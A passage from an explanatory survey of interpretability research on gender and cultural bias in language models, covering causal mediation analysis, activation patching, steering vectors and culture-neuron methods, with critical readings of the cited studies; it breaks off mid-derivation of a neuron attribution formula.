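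One of the smaller findings may rest on a labelling mistake. Vig and colleagues report much larger effects for stereotypically female professions than for male ones (129.36 and 15.16 in GPT-2 small), and suggest that stereotypes about women's work are narrower. But their list contains 130 professions that lean male and only 29 that lean female, so the overall average should be close to the male figure. In every trained model, it is much closer to the female one. The two labels may be swapped, or "female" may refer to prompts in which "woman" replaced the profession.

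Using only "he" and "she" leaves out other ways of referring to a person. Vig and colleagues also ran a version with "they", replacing the profession with "person". The effects were much smaller, between 7.5 and 12.5 in the four models from distil to large, and were spread evenly over the layers. The researchers took this as a sign that GPT-2 had not learned a distinct representation of gender-neutral reference. But "person" doesn't predict "they" as strongly as "man" predicts "he", and "they" can also mean several people, so the test may have been too weak.

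Leaving out "they" can also distort a comparison between "he" and "she". *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that prompts resembling a bias test made models favour "they" more and "he" less, while the change for "she" varied between models. If some of the probability of "he" moves to "they", the ratio of "he" to "she" falls, which looks like more bias for a nurse and less for a doctor.

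### Repeating the analysis on debiased models

In *What Changed?*, Jeoung and Diesner (2022) used causal mediation analysis to see what happens inside GPT-2 small when researchers try to remove its gender bias. They tested two debiasing techniques. One trains the model on text with the gendered words swapped, so that "her study" becomes "his study". The other uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and so weakens associations between words. They also trained versions of the model to detect toxic comments, using the public Jigsaw dataset.

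With four templates and the same 169 professions, the total effect was 2.865 in the original model, 2.046 after training on swapped text and 1.858 with dropout. In the Jigsaw models it was far lower, between 0.092 and 0.122. Jeoung and Diesner suggest that training for a new task may itself remove bias. A less encouraging explanation is that the model became worse at predicting words. A model that no longer favours "he" after "man" also has a total effect near zero, and the untrained GPT-2 in the earlier study scored 0.12 on a similar set of prompts.

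The absolute numbers are hard to interpret. The original model's overall effect (2.865) is lower than its effects for male professions (3.964) and female professions (30.227), so it can't be an ordinary average of the two. Comparisons between the models are probably safer.

The neurons with the largest effects were again in the embedding and the first layer, and these also changed most after debiasing and further training. The intervention is the same as before, so the same objection applies to the concentration in early layers. The strongest heads were in layer 0 in the original model, layers 1 and 5 after training on swapped text, and layer 10 after training on Jigsaw. Vig and colleagues had found the strongest heads of the same original model in layers 4 and 5, so the two studies' results differ even before debiasing.

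Dropout lowered the total effect by about a third, but two other tests of the same models showed more bias. The score on CrowS-Pairs, which checks whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences, rose slightly from 56.87 to 57.63. On a test of associations between gendered terms and fields such as maths and the arts, the score rose from −0.023 (almost no bias) to 0.850 (a strong association). A component that mediates one measure of bias may have little effect on another.

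### Results from newer models

The GPT-2 studies by Vig and colleagues and by Jeoung and Diesner are now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-2 is tiny and follows instructions poorly. Later researchers have studied similar questions in more recent open models, though not always with the same method.

The closest successor is *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which kept the ratio but searched for the group of heads with the largest joint effect instead of ranking heads by their separate effects. In Qwen3-1.7B this made little difference. On Winobias, the best 40% of heads had an effect of 0.097 when chosen jointly and 0.092 when chosen separately. In Llama-3.2-1B, the figures were 2.747 and 0.415. So choosing heads by their separate effects can work well in one small model and very poorly in another, although a ratio can again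 exaggerate the difference.

The choice of search also affected which heads were identified as important. In GPT-2 small, the joint search and the ranking by separate effects had a Jaccard similarity of 0.44, meaning that both methods chose 44% of the heads that either chose. Yan and colleagues also tested 1,000 random groups, each containing 10% of that model's heads. On Winobias, the best random group had an effect of 0.080, compared with 0.111 for the best group they found. In GPT-2 XL, the random group did much worse, at 0.221 compared with 0.546. A small group of heads with a large effect is therefore not always special, so a study should show how random groups of the same size perform.

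In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. One of their prompts refers to a technician as "they" and then to a customer as "she", and the model has to choose the next pronoun for the technician. The context supports "they", the most recent pronoun is "she", and the stereotype of a technician suggests "he". Each influence favors a different pronoun, so the researchers can tell the influences apart.

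Trinley and colleagues found directions in the residual stream for all three influences in the six models where they ran the full search. Swapping the contents of these directions between prompts could change the pronoun. The directions for the stereotype overlapped with those for the correct pairing of person and pronoun, while those for the most recent pronoun were more distinct. The depth of these directions varied between models. The paper gives two different sets of layers for OLMo-2-7B (8, 6 and 0 in one place, and 14, 16 and 14 in another), so the exact layers deserve little weight.

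They also switched off heads that seemed to copy a person's pronoun. In OLMo-2-7B, switching off 11 of these heads lowered accuracy from 0.80 to 0.16, while switching off 11 random heads had no effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, switching off 11 pronoun-copying heads lowered accuracy by only 0.04, the same drop as with random heads. These numbers are rough because each model had only 50 test examples, but they suggest that sparsity differs between models and is not a general property of transformers.

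Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, found clusters of heads in Qwen2.5-7B, around layer 8 and in layers 14 to 17, that attended more to whichever answer the model chose, stereotyped or opposite. But a classifier could predict the type of answer from the hidden states of most layers they tested, including layers where the heads showed little such preference. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) reports that layers 0 and 8 of a model with 1,024 heads differed most between stereotyped and other pairings of pronoun and occupation. Neither result comes from an intervention, so neither shows which parts cause the bias.

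### From gender to culture

*Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (2025) takes a first step from gender towards culture by examining both gender bias and nationality bias in GPT-2 and Llama-2. For nationality, it tests whether a model tends to follow a nationality with positive or negative words. It concludes that both biases lie mostly in certain layers and connections between components, but Trinley and colleagues describe the sets of connections it found as highly unstable. Both can be true if a few connections always account for most of the bias but a small change in the task alters which ones they are. The measured outcome also avoids most of the difficulty of culture, since positive and negative words are opposites, unlike cultural differences such as what two countries eat for breakfast.

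A study of cultural knowledge changes a variable with many possible values. The 16 countries and regions in BLEnD, for example, give 240 ordered pairs. A component might separate China from South Korea but do nothing for Iran and Mexico, and an average over all pairs would hide this. It is better to report effects for each pair in both directions, because copying a value into a prompt and removing it can give very different results, as in the invented neuron example.

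Culture also has no neutral point like the ratio of 1. A prompt that names no country already reflects the model's cultural default. If that default is American, using such a prompt as the baseline could make a component that handles American culture look unimportant.

"He" can be compared with "she", but the popular family game in South Korea has no opposite. The earlier example compared it with the Chinese answer, but Yan and colleagues describe a measure that requires only one answer. For "Steve Jobs was the founder of", they add noise to the prompt's embeddings, copy some of the resulting states into a normal run, and record how far the probability of "Apple" falls. The same method could work for a festival or a dish. But the noise removes all the prompt's information about its subject, so a large drop shows that the component carries information needed for the answer, not that this information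 concerns a culture.

Many cultural answers take several tokens and can be scored in more than one way. Vig and colleagues used the geometric mean of the token probabilities for their longer continuations, while Yan and colleagues used the ordinary average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model splits "yutnori" into three tokens with probabilities of 0.02, 0.90 and 0.95, and gives "mahjong" a single token with a probability of 0.05.

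| Score | yutnori | mahjong |
|---|---|---|
| Product (probability of the whole word) | 0.017 | 0.05 |
| Geometric mean | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary average | 0.62 | 0.05 |

The model is about three times as likely to write "mahjong" as "yutnori", yet both averages score "yutnori" much higher. Once the model has written the first token of "yutnori", the other two are nearly certain, and their high probabilities raise the word's average. Averaging also shrinks the effect of an intervention. Doubling the probability of the first token doubles that of the whole word but raises the geometric mean by only 26%. The change in the logarithm of the product avoids both problems, and because it compares the same word before and after the intervention, the word's length matters less.

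Studies of gender could avoid the issue by leaving out words that are split into several tokens. Vig and colleagues kept only professions that GPT-2 stores as one token, and Trinley and colleagues left out newer pronouns such as "xe" partly because models usually split them. The same rule would harm a study of culture. Tokenisers tend to keep common words whole and split rare ones, so the rule would remove many names from less documented cultures while keeping widely used ones such as "pizza".

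The hardest problem is separating knowledge from stereotype. With gender, researchers can at least say that a nurse's pronoun shouldn't depend on the profession, but cultural answers are supposed to change with the country, so a large total effect may be a sign of competence. Trinley and colleagues' design suggests a partial solution. For example, a text might say that Yuki, who lives in Osaka, has toast every morning, and that a guest then mentions eating chilaquiles in Mexico. The model has to say what Yuki had for breakfast the next day. "Toast" follows the text, "chilaquiles" repeats the latest food, and "rice" follows the stereotype.

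This separates a stereotype from what the text says about one person, but not from general knowledge about a country. That requires questions where the best-known association is wrong, such as a famous national dish that few people there eat at home. Such questions are hard to collect, because a country's famous dishes are often popular there too. The overlap between stereotype and correct pairing in the pronoun study suggests that, even with good questions, the same components may carry both the stereotype and the general knowledge.

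## Finding the layers where cultural context takes effect

In the GPT-2 experiments, the mediator was a neuron or an attention head. It can also be much larger, such as the whole residual stream vector of one token after a given layer. In a form of activation patching, researchers copy that vector from one run of a model into another and measure how the answer changes. This is a common way to look for the layers where a country's name or a user's background begins to affect the answer.

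### The procedure

*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for people outside the field, presents activation patching as an application of causal mediation analysis. Its example uses "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the source prompt and "The Colosseum is in" as the target prompt. The researcher runs the source prompt and saves its vectors, then runs the target prompt twice, first normally and then with one of its vectors replaced by a saved one. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", that saved vector was enough to change it.

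This is a natural indirect effect. In the notation used for gender bias, the researcher compares *y*(Colosseum, Eiffel Tower) with *y*(Colosseum, Colosseum).

For a cultural question, the source prompt might begin with "I live in Turkey" and the target prompt might leave that line out. The researcher patches one layer at a time and plots the outcome against the layer. *Test, then Route* (2026), a study of how models follow if-then rules, measures the outcome as:

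*R* = (LD after patching − LD of target) / (LD of source − LD of target)

LD is the logit difference, so the 70% in the family-game example was an *R* of 0.7. In the study, an answer counts as changed only if the two options together keep at least 30% of the probability. Without that rule, a patch that wrecked the output could count as a success just because it left one option slightly more likely than the other.

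A patch that changes nothing is harder to interpret. The relevant information may be in both the patched vector and other tokens, and later layers may use those other copies to restore the original answer. *PatchLens* instead takes the lack of change to mean that the information is somewhere else.

### Why late layers always look important

The curve's endpoints are fixed before anyone runs the experiment. Suppose both prompts end with "Answer:" and the researcher patches the last token. Before the first layer, that token's vector is the same in both prompts, so swapping it has no effect. After the final layer, the model computes the next word from that vector alone, so swapping it changes the answer to the other prompt's. No direct path around the mediator remains, so the indirect effect equals the total effect. The curve must therefore rise from 0 to 1, whether the prompts are about festivals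 or arithmetic.

In *Can you map it to English?*, Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2025) collected reading questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly in English but incorrectly in another language, then copied vectors from the English run into the failed run. For 148 Italian failures, patching the last token in the early layers corrected few answers. The share corrected rose sharply at layer 16 and reached nearly 100% at the final layer, where the model was just giving the English run's answer.

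They also patched the second-to-last token. This began to work at layer 14, but the effect dropped steeply in the last layers, by which time the Italian run's answer was already set. This rise and fall can't come from copying at the final layer, so it is better evidence that the middle layers matter.

Some copying can happen in the middle layers too, because the vector may already contain the letter of the answer. To check, Ravisankar and colleagues patched in vectors from unrelated English questions whose correct answer had the same letter. At layer 14, patching the second-to-last token with the vector from the matching question corrected 68.9% of the Italian failures. The unrelated question also corrected some of these, leaving 41.2% of the failures that only the matching question corrected. For the other 27.7%, the letter or something equally general was enough.

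A late peak is therefore weak evidence of where cultural context takes effect. Chelombitko and colleagues report that patching on mythology prompts has its effect mainly in the last third of the network, but copying alone could produce a peak there.

Even an effect in the middle layers doesn't show which layers computed the information, because the vector after layer 20 contains everything the first 20 layers added. If patches at the last token start to have an effect at layer 20, the information has reached that token by then. The model may have computed what "Turkey" implies much earlier, at the token "Turkey", and only moved the result to the last token later.

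### Which token, which direction, and swaps or noise

The choice of which token to patch can determine which layers seem important. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), the model is given a sentence in which a linguist or an actor will see the student, then completes "the student will be seen by the". Patching works at the subject (the linguist or actor) in early layers and at the final token in late layers. A study of "I live in Turkey" that patched only "Turkey" would probably point to earlier layers than one that patched only the last token, even in the same model. The last token is often the only practical choice, because prompts in two languages may have no other tokens that line up.

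The direction of the patch also matters, as it did for the hypothetical neuron in the nurse example. Suppose the model stores the country's identity in two places and the researcher patches only one. If either place is enough, adding the context there will produce the local answer, but removing it won't change that answer, because the other place still holds the country's identity. If both places are necessary, adding the context to one won't produce the local answer, but removing it from one will eliminate that answer.

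Patching in either direction reveals nothing that the two prompts share. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) illustrates this with prompts about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden. Patching between them finds components that distinguish the two people but misses components that process political leaders in general. Likewise, patching between China and South Korea can miss whatever the model uses for every question about games.

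The researcher can make the target prompt by swapping words or by adding random noise to the embeddings of the important words. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts. They patched the outputs of five neighbouring MLPs at a time in GPT-2 XL, at the last token of the subject. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hardly visible with swapped words. When they varied the number of MLPs patched at a time, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped words.

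Noise seems to damage the model as well as remove information. Zhang and Nanda tested GPT-2 small on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". The heads that copy the name normally put 58% of their attention on "Mary", but after noise they put 26% on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring the heads that guide these name-copying heads recovered the full logit difference after a swap, but only about half of it after noise.

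Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping tokens where possible, and adding noise where the tokens can't be aligned or no comparable word exists. They don't dismiss all results from noise. On some arithmetic tasks, swaps gave the sharper peak. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching*, the model can still answer correctly with slightly less noise than a well-known earlier study used. This sensitivity to the amount of noise is a problem for questions about festivals or dishes, where a one-token substitute is often hard to find and noise is the obvious alternative.

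Two other choices changed the apparent location in GPT-2 XL. In the swapped prompts, the effect at the last subject token was 4.33 times the effect at the middle tokens when Zhang and Nanda measured probability, but only 1.22 times when they measured the logit difference. Patching several MLPs together also exaggerated the peak, which was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the separate effects for joint patches of three, five and ten MLPs. A peak from a joint patch belongs to the whole group of layers, so it makes sense to try single layers first.

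### Stated and unstated context in Gemma-2-9B

In one of the most detailed patching studies of culture, Veselovsky and colleagues used 11,974 two-option questions covering Bangladesh, France, Russia, Turkey and the United States. Some ask which name or city is most likely to be the user's, some come from CulturalBench, and OpenAI's o1-preview wrote others about food, traditions and laws.

The gap between stated context (in English) and unstated context (in the local language) was usually above 10 percentage points. It was 35 points in Gemma-2-9B, 22 in Gemma-2-27B, 37 in Llama-3.1-8B and 20 in Llama-3.1-70B. The largest gap, 68 points, was for the multilingual model Aya-8B in Bengali. Aya gave no valid answer to 11% to 18% of the questions without context, depending on the dataset, which may explain part of its gap. Reasonable uncertainty may explain another part, since someone who writes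 in French might live in Senegal.

Veselovsky and colleagues then patched the last token in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 42 layers. The target prompt might offer "(1) George" and "(2) Sergey" as common names, in English and with no country stated. The model answers "1". The source prompt is the same question in Russian, with the labels A and B. There are three possible outcomes:

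| Answer after patching | What the copied vector did |
|---|---|
| 1 (George) | It did not change the choice |
| 2 (Sergey) | It changed the choice, and the target run found its own label for it |
| B (Sergey) | It carried over the source run's finished answer |

Patches in the early layers left the answer at "1". The probability of "2" rose sharply around layer 23 and dropped around layer 30, after which the model nearly always answered "B". These "B" answers are the copying problem again, but here the labels make it visible. Without the labels, "Sergey" would have looked like a success through the final layer.

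In a second set of pairs, both prompts were in the local language and only the source stated the country. The effect rose and fell at the same layers and was stronger. These pairs are better evidence about culture because a change of language can't explain the vector's effect. The pattern was also similar across languages and kinds of question.

Changing the labels doesn't rule out every shortcut. As the paper describes the pairs, both prompts list the options in the same order, so a vector encoding "the second option" would produce "2" just as well as one encoding "the Russian name". Running every question in both orders doesn't solve this, because the order changes in both prompts. Reordering the options in only one prompt, as in the family-game example, would solve it.

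Veselovsky and colleagues suggest that the model adapts its picture of the world to a culture in these middle layers. Gemma may instead use layers 23 to 30 to choose an option and look up its label, whatever the question is about. One could test this by patching between "Which planet is closest to the sun?" and "Which planet is farthest from the sun?", with the same change of labels. If the rise and fall came at the same layers, they would reflect how the model handles multiple choice.

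### Steering with an average difference

Patching replaces everything in a vector, including details of the particular question. To isolate what the cultural context adds, Veselovsky and colleagues calculated a steering vector for each culture. They took the last token's vector after layer *j*, written *hⱼ*(*x*) for prompt *x*, and subtracted one average from another:

*vⱼ* = (1/|*D*⁺|) Σ *hⱼ*(*x*) − (1/|*D*⁻|) Σ *hⱼ*(*x*)

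The first sum runs over *D*⁺, the set of prompts that state the country, and the second over *D*⁻, the same questions without that line. |*D*⁺| and |*D*⁻| are the numbers of prompts. The researchers then added the steering vector to the token vectors at that layer as the model generated its answer:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α subtracts the steering vector. Suppose each vector has only two coordinates. Two questions give (1, 4) and (3, 0) without a country, and (2, 4) and (6, 0) with "I live in Turkey". The averages are (2, 2) and (4, 2), so *v* is (2, 0). Adding "I live in Turkey" moved the first question by 1 and the second by 3, but steering with α = 1 moves both by 2, which loses the difference between the questions.

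Steering Gemma helped from about layer 19 to about layer 28, roughly in line with the patching results. *YaPO* (2026) used similar patching to choose where to steer Gemma-2-9B and also settled on layer 28. The next table gives the share of local answers when the steering vectors came from prompts in the local languages. The last column is the share of the gap between unstated and stated context that steering closed.

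| Questions | Unstated | Steered | Stated | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 42.6% | 79.7% | 100% | 65% |
| Names | 60.7% | 73.7% | 90.9% | 43% |
| Written by o1-preview | 55.7% | 60.6% | 78.6% | 21% |
| CulturalBench | 75.2% | 76.9% | 86.0% | 16% |
| Bangladesh | 62.1% | 77.7% | 88.3% | 60% |
| France | 59.7% | 67.2% | 89.5% | 25% |
| Russia | 55.1% | 74.4% | 85.8% | 63% |
| Turkey | 56.0% | 70.1% | 91.3% | 40% |
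| United States | 59.9% | 74.3% | 89.5% | 49% |

The researchers chose the best layer and strength for each culture. If they chose them using the same questions that produced these scores, the scores are somewhat too high.

Steering worked best on cities and names, where the model only has to link Istanbul to Turkey. Veselovsky and colleagues also calculated a steering vector from the names questions alone and found that it did about as well on the other tasks, so they call the effect independent of the task. But both vectors gained only 1.7 points on CulturalBench, whose questions are about customs. The results support a general signal for "choose the option from this country" better than a general store of cultural knowledge.

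A steering vector from English prompts also worked on prompts in other languages, so the signal doesn't seem tied to the prompt's language. Subtracting the English version of the Russian question from the Russian version, with no country stated in either, gave a weaker vector that improved scores by about 7%.

Steering may have an advantage over stating the country in the prompt when the model writes freely. The researchers sampled 30 responses to each of 24 writing prompts. Stating the country made the responses more alike, while steering kept most of their variety. GPT-4o rated the steered responses as less stereotypical than those from prompts that stated the country, except in French, and as more faithful to the culture, except in Turkish.

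Some of the sample outputs describe the culture of a nearby country instead of the target. When the researchers steered Gemma towards Turkey and asked for a traditional dance, it described the dabke, which it placed in Lebanon, Syria, Jordan and Palestine. When they asked for a local recipe, it gave muhammara, "from Syria". Steering towards Bangladesh produced Bharatanatyam, a dance from Tamil Nadu in India. These are only a few examples, but they suggest that a steering vector can point to a broad region without identifying the country.

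### A universal vector, or just "not American"?

Veselovsky and colleagues also asked whether one steering vector could make the model adapt to whichever culture matched the language of the prompt. For each culture, they averaged the steering vectors of the other four and tested the result on the culture left out. This "universal" vector raised the share of local answers from 55.1–62.1% without steering to 63.8–69.1%.

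They recognized that for four of the five cultures, the vector might only have steered the model away from the American answer, because every question had two options and one was always American. Their appendix supports this suspicion. For questions about the United States, the universal vector worked best at a strength of −2, which means they had to subtract the average of the Bangladeshi, French, Russian and Turkish vectors to get more American answers.

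They therefore repeated the test with five options, one from each culture:

| Culture | Unstated | Universal vector | Culture's own vector | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 41.8% | 53.7% | 71.9% | 86.3% |
| France | 23.3% | 29.2% | 30.8% | 86.0% |
| Russia | 28.6% | 56.5% | 54.2% | 91.4% |
| Turkey | 28.5% | 44.1% | 52.6% | 84.1% |
| United States | 21.9% | 37.1% | 59.6% | 84.8% |

The model could still have made some of these gains just by avoiding the American option. Suppose it chose that option for 35% of the Turkish questions before steering. If steering ruled the option out and the model spread those answers over the other options in proportion to their original shares, the Turkish share would rise from 28.5% to about 44%, which matches the table. For Russia, the model would need to have chosen the American option for about half the questions. Reporting how often the model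 chose each option before and after steering would show whether this explanation is right.

With five options, adding the universal vector raised the share of American answers from 21.9% to 37.1%, although the vector came entirely from other cultures. This is the best evidence that the vector carries something more general than "not American", but it is modest. The researchers report the best of 35 combinations of layer and strength for each culture, and one of the strengths was zero, so steering could never appear to do harm. A gain as small as France's 5.9 points could easily come from picking the best combination. Veselovsky and colleagues also call the universal vector preliminary.

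### Shuffled and averaged patches

When a patch changes an answer, the copied vector may have supplied either the answer to that question or a general instruction that would work for any question. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) separate these possibilities for the language a model writes in. Their controls would work equally well for culture.

They found texts that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another, such as well from Hindi to English and badly from Kashmiri to Chinese. They then patched the last token of the failing prompt in four ways:

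| Patch | Vector | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | From the successful run on the same text | Whether anything useful transfers, general or specific |
| Shuffled | From a successful run on a different text | Whether the effect needs this text's content |
| Mean | The average over all successful runs, scaled back to normal length | Whether the effect needs any single text's content |
| Mean difference | The average successful vector minus the average failing one, added to the failing run's own vector | Whether one direction is enough |

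If the shuffled patch works as well as the matched one, the content of the text can't be the reason. The mean patch tests the same thing using one vector for every text. This vector is rescaled because averaging shortens vectors, and a patch could fail just because its vector is too short. The mean-difference patch leaves the rest of the original vector in place, so its success can't come from erasing what the failing run had computed. It is calculated the same way as the steering vector used for culture.

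In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, the patches did very little before layer 15. When the successful run translated into English, all four patches took effect together between layers 15 and 16. The researchers scored the output from 0 to 100 on its overlap with the correct English translation. The patches raised this score by 5.8 to 8.0 points at layer 15 and by 28.5 to 31.8 points at layer 16. Matched and shuffled patches had indistinguishable effects, so at this stage the vector was pushing the output towards English in general.

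Content began to transfer one layer later. For pairs that already shared an output language, the matched patch improved the translation by 1.79 points at layer 17, while the shuffled patch worsened it by 2.35. The contrast was much sharper on four-option reading questions, where accuracy with the matched patch rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. The shuffled and mean patches levelled off at 26% and 24%, about chance.

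The switch to a specific language other than English came later still, at around layer 24. Qwen3.5-9B showed the same order (English at layer 18, content at 19 and the final language at 28), as did Llama-3.1-8B (layers 13, 14 and 24). The stages were less distinct in Llama because the change to English was gradual and the matched patch had a small advantage from the start.

None of this shows where a model represents culture. A model can write fluent Turkish and still suggest American names. A similar experiment on culture would be straightforward. The researcher would copy the vector from a question about names that states "I live in Turkey" into a question about drinks that states no country. If the model then chose rakı over whiskey, the vector would be carrying information about Turkey rather than the answer to the first question. Placing the Turkish option first in one prompt and second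 in the other would also control for option order.

Steering with the same vector for every question closed between 16% and 65% of the gap, depending on the task, which suggests that some of the signal is general. The rest of the gap may depend on the particular question, or closing it may require changes at several layers or tokens that one vector can't supply.

The same caution applies to failed patches. When Qian and Scherrer tried to switch the output between closely related languages, the matched patch succeeded in at most 12% of cases for Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish and 8% for Ukrainian and Russian. The model must distinguish these languages somewhere, since it can write them. Qian and Scherrer note that the signal may be in other tokens or spread over several layers. Similarly, a patch that failed to separate two neighbouring cultures, such as those of Turkey and Syria, wouldn't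 show that the model treats them as the same.

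## Finding neurons that carry cultural knowledge

Patching a token's whole vector can narrow the location of cultural context to a few layers, but each layer still contains thousands of neurons. Gemma-3-12B, a Google model used in several of the studies below, has 737,280 MLP neurons across 48 layers, so removing them one at a time would take that many runs for every question. Researchers therefore give each neuron a score that is quick to compute, then switch off the highest-scoring neurons together to see what the model loses.

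An MLP neuron in these models computes a gate from the incoming vector and multiplies it by a second number. It then scales a fixed vector by the product and adds the result to the residual stream. The neuron "fires" when its gate is above zero. Masking the neuron sets its gate to zero, so it adds nothing.

Activation methods score a neuron by counting how often it fires on material from a culture, while attribution methods score it by estimating how much the model's answer would change without it. The two scores can disagree badly, because a neuron can fire without affecting the answer.

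### Counting how often a neuron fires

Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, adapted a method for finding language neurons and called the result culture activation probability entropy, or CAPE. For each neuron, they measure *q*ₘ, the share of tokens in culture *m*'s texts on which it fires. They divide each *q*ₘ by the sum over all cultures, which gives shares *p*ₘ that add up to one, and compute the entropy:

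*H* = −Σ *p*ₘ log *p*ₘ

Suppose a neuron fires on 30% of the tokens in Persian texts and on 2% in texts from each of five other cultures. Its shares are 0.75 for Persian and 0.05 for each of the others, so *H* is 0.96. A neuron that fired equally often for all six would score log 6, or 1.79. Low entropy means a neuron fires mainly on texts from few cultures, and Namazifard and Galke kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest values. Entropy doesn't depend on how often a neuron fires overall (firing rates of 3% and 0.2% would also give 0.96), so the language version of the method also requires a minimum firing rate in at least one language.

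The texts came from 69 datasets of idioms, survey statements, etiquette, poetry and other material, totaling 85.2 million tokens. They cover six cultures, which the study pairs with English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian. To separate culture from language, Namazifard and Galke found language neurons by running the same calculation on Wikipedia, with 100 million tokens per language, and removed these from the set of culture neurons. On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons remained as "pure" ones.

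In four models, masking a culture's neurons made the model worse at predicting that culture's texts and had little effect on its predictions of other cultures' texts. Masking random neurons had almost no effect. Masking the pure neurons accounted for about 76.3% of the damage from masking all the culture neurons. Most of these neurons were in the upper layers.

I doubt the subtraction removes language as thoroughly as the word "pure" implies. → 

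The Wikipedia step identifies only neurons that are language-specific in encyclopaedia articles, but the cultural texts include slang, dialect and verse. A neuron for informal Danish could be inactive on Wikipedia and so count as purely cultural. The cutoffs are also sharp, so a neuron that just misses the lowest 1% for language counts as unrelated to language. The outcome measure doesn't show whether the selected neurons carry culture or language, because it averages over every token, and most tokens in any text are ordinary words.

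Namazifard and Galke also found no pure neuron shared by all six cultures, which they take as evidence that cultural representations are highly specific. But their method selects neurons with low entropy, which excludes neurons that fire equally for all cultures, so it was unlikely to find a shared one.

Yamamoto could not reproduce CAPE on Gemma-3-12B. Only 60 of 412 Danish culture neurons and 80 of 477 German ones remained after the subtraction, compared with 2,462 of 3,897 Chinese ones. Masking the pure neurons barely affected the model's predictions, and masking any of the sets left scores on BLEnD, CulturalBench and NormAd almost unchanged. Yamamoto suspects that most of the culture neurons are actually language neurons. The replication also has limitations, since it used the instruction-tuned model instead of the original's base model and asked all the benchmark questions in English,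 the language in which masking had the weakest effects.

### Neurons active when language and culture match

Ying and colleagues used activations to investigate why models often answer questions about China better in Chinese than in English. They recorded the five most active neurons in each layer while the model generated its answer, and called these the key neurons. For a question asked in both languages, the share of specialised Chinese neurons is:

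*p* = (key neurons in Chinese that are not key in English) / (all key neurons in Chinese)

Ying and colleagues computed this share for questions about the United States and for questions about China. In Llama-3-8B, the share was higher for the local culture in Chinese, Indonesian, Korean and Persian, the languages in which the model answered local questions better than it did in English. The share was lower in Sundanese, which gave no such advantage. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern, with a higher share in Chinese and Korean and a lower one in Persian and Sundanese. Spanish did not fit the pattern, which they attribute to its similarity to English.

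The researchers read the result as a sign that matching language and culture lets the model access knowledge it can't fully reach in English. A more mundane explanation is that the answers contain different words. An answer about American sport may include "Super Bowl" in both languages, while an answer about a Chinese snack shares few tokens with its English version. Because the researchers recorded neurons while the model was answering, different words alone could raise the share.

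They also found a correlation of 0.95 between the number of key neurons Llama-3-8B used on a set of English questions and its score on that set, but longer or more varied answers would also activate more neurons. They masked key neurons only to choose the cutoff of five per layer, at which scores dropped sharply on American questions but hardly moved on a science test. They did not mask the specialised neurons separately, so the results don't show that these neurons cause the advantage.

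### Culture neurons in models that read images

*Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Choenni and colleagues, 2026) applies activation scores to models that take both pictures and text. The questions cover 25 cultural groups. One shows tilgul, an Indian sweet made from sesame and jaggery, and asks at which festival people usually eat it. All the questions are in English, which removes the overlap with language that affects CAPE.

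The study compared several scores, including entropy, and introduced the contrastive activation margin (ConAct), which is a neuron's firing rate for its top culture minus its rate for the runner-up. A neuron that fires on 30% of tokens for Indonesia, 28% for Malaysia and 5% for every other culture gets a margin of only 2 points, even though its Indonesian rate is far above average. The researchers used half the questions to select 1% of the MLP neurons for each culture, then masked those neurons when running the model on the other half.

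| Model | Score used | Same culture | Other cultures | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | ConAct | −5.52 | −0.64 | −0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Entropy | +0.56 | +0.61 | −0.19 |
| Pangea-7B | ConAct | −4.33 | −0.72 | +1.02 |
| Pangea-7B | Entropy | −0.74 | −0.37 | +1.02 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | ConAct | −1.39 | −0.63 | −0.50 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | Entropy | −4.43 | −4.44 | −0.50 |

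The numbers are changes in accuracy in percentage points. With ConAct, two of the three models lost noticeably more accuracy on the culture whose neurons the researchers had masked. Entropy did not identify culture-specific neurons in any model. In LLaVA, masking the neurons it identified lowered accuracy equally for every culture.

Both the effects and the test sets are small. Many cultures have 100 to 200 test questions, so a drop of 5 points is often fewer than ten answers. When Zhao and colleagues split India by language, masking the neurons for Marathi raised the Marathi score by 4 points. They suggest that masking may have removed misleading features, but with only 101 questions, the increase could also be due to chance.

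The paper is inconsistent about where these neurons are. Its introduction places them in the middle to late layers, its results report clusters in the first layer and in layers 6 to 8 of the 28 in Qwen2.5-VL, and its closing analysis places them in "early to mid decoder layers". The layer counts support the earlier location for Qwen2.5-VL and Pangea, whose language components are closely related. In LLaVA, ConAct selects neurons mostly in layers 0 to 6, while a score based on distance from the average firing rate selects them mostly in layers 15 to 24, so the choice of score can shift the apparent location by more than half the network.

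### Estimating the effect of removing a neuron

Attribution methods score each neuron by its effect on the probability of the correct answer. Let *P*(*u*) be that probability when a researcher sets the neuron to *u*, and let *ū* be the neuron's value in a normal run. The neuron's contribution is *P*(*ū*) − *P*(0), but measuring it directly takes a separate run for every neuron.

Calculus provides a shortcut. Close to *ū*, the curve *P* is nearly a straight line with slope *P*′(*ū*):

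*P*(*u*) ≈ *P*(*ū*) + *P*′(*ū*) × (*u* − *ū*)

Setting *u* to 0 and rearranging gives:

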